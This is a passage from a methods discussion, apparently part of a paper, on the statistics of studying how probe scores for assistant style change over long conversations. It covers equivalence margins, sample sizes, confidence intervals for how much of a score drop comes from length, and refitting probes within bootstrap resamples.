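Ding and colleagues set such a limit when they studied compaction, in which a coding tool shortens a long history to save space. They measured the gap in assistant style between real sessions and filler on a scale from 0 to 3, and decided in advance to count a change of up to 0.08 as no change. The average change over 169 compactions was −0.03. Fixing the limit in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that suits the result, but this limit was generous because the average gap was only 0.165. Compaction could have removed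 almost half of that gap and still counted as making no difference.

For a probe, the limit should be small compared with the fall under study. With the ±0.2 interval above, 100 conversations are too few to show that a score changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. That would take about 400, even if the estimated change were exactly zero.

### Uncertainty about each cause's share

A researcher with a neutral baseline can estimate the share of a fall that comes from length by dividing the fall after neutral turns by the fall after the real conversation. This ratio is much less certain than either fall. Suppose a score falls by 0.63 after the conversation and by 0.20 after neutral turns, each with an independent standard error of 0.1. The estimated share is 32%, but the approximate 95% interval runs from about 0% to 64%. If the score falls by only 0.33 after the conversation, as it does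 for focus, the estimate is 61% and the interval runs from −9% to 130%.

Using the same topics in both conditions and resampling them together may narrow the interval, since a topic that lowers one score may also lower the other. When the falls are small, the two amounts and their difference, each reported with an interval, are more informative than a percentage.

The share that a refitted probe recovers has an extra source of error, because the probe depends on the conversations used to train it. The researcher should therefore refit the probe in every bootstrap sample, drawing the training and test conversations separately so that copies of one conversation can't end up in both. Using the same refitted probe for every sample would leave this error out of the interval and make the split between readout and representation look more certain than it is.
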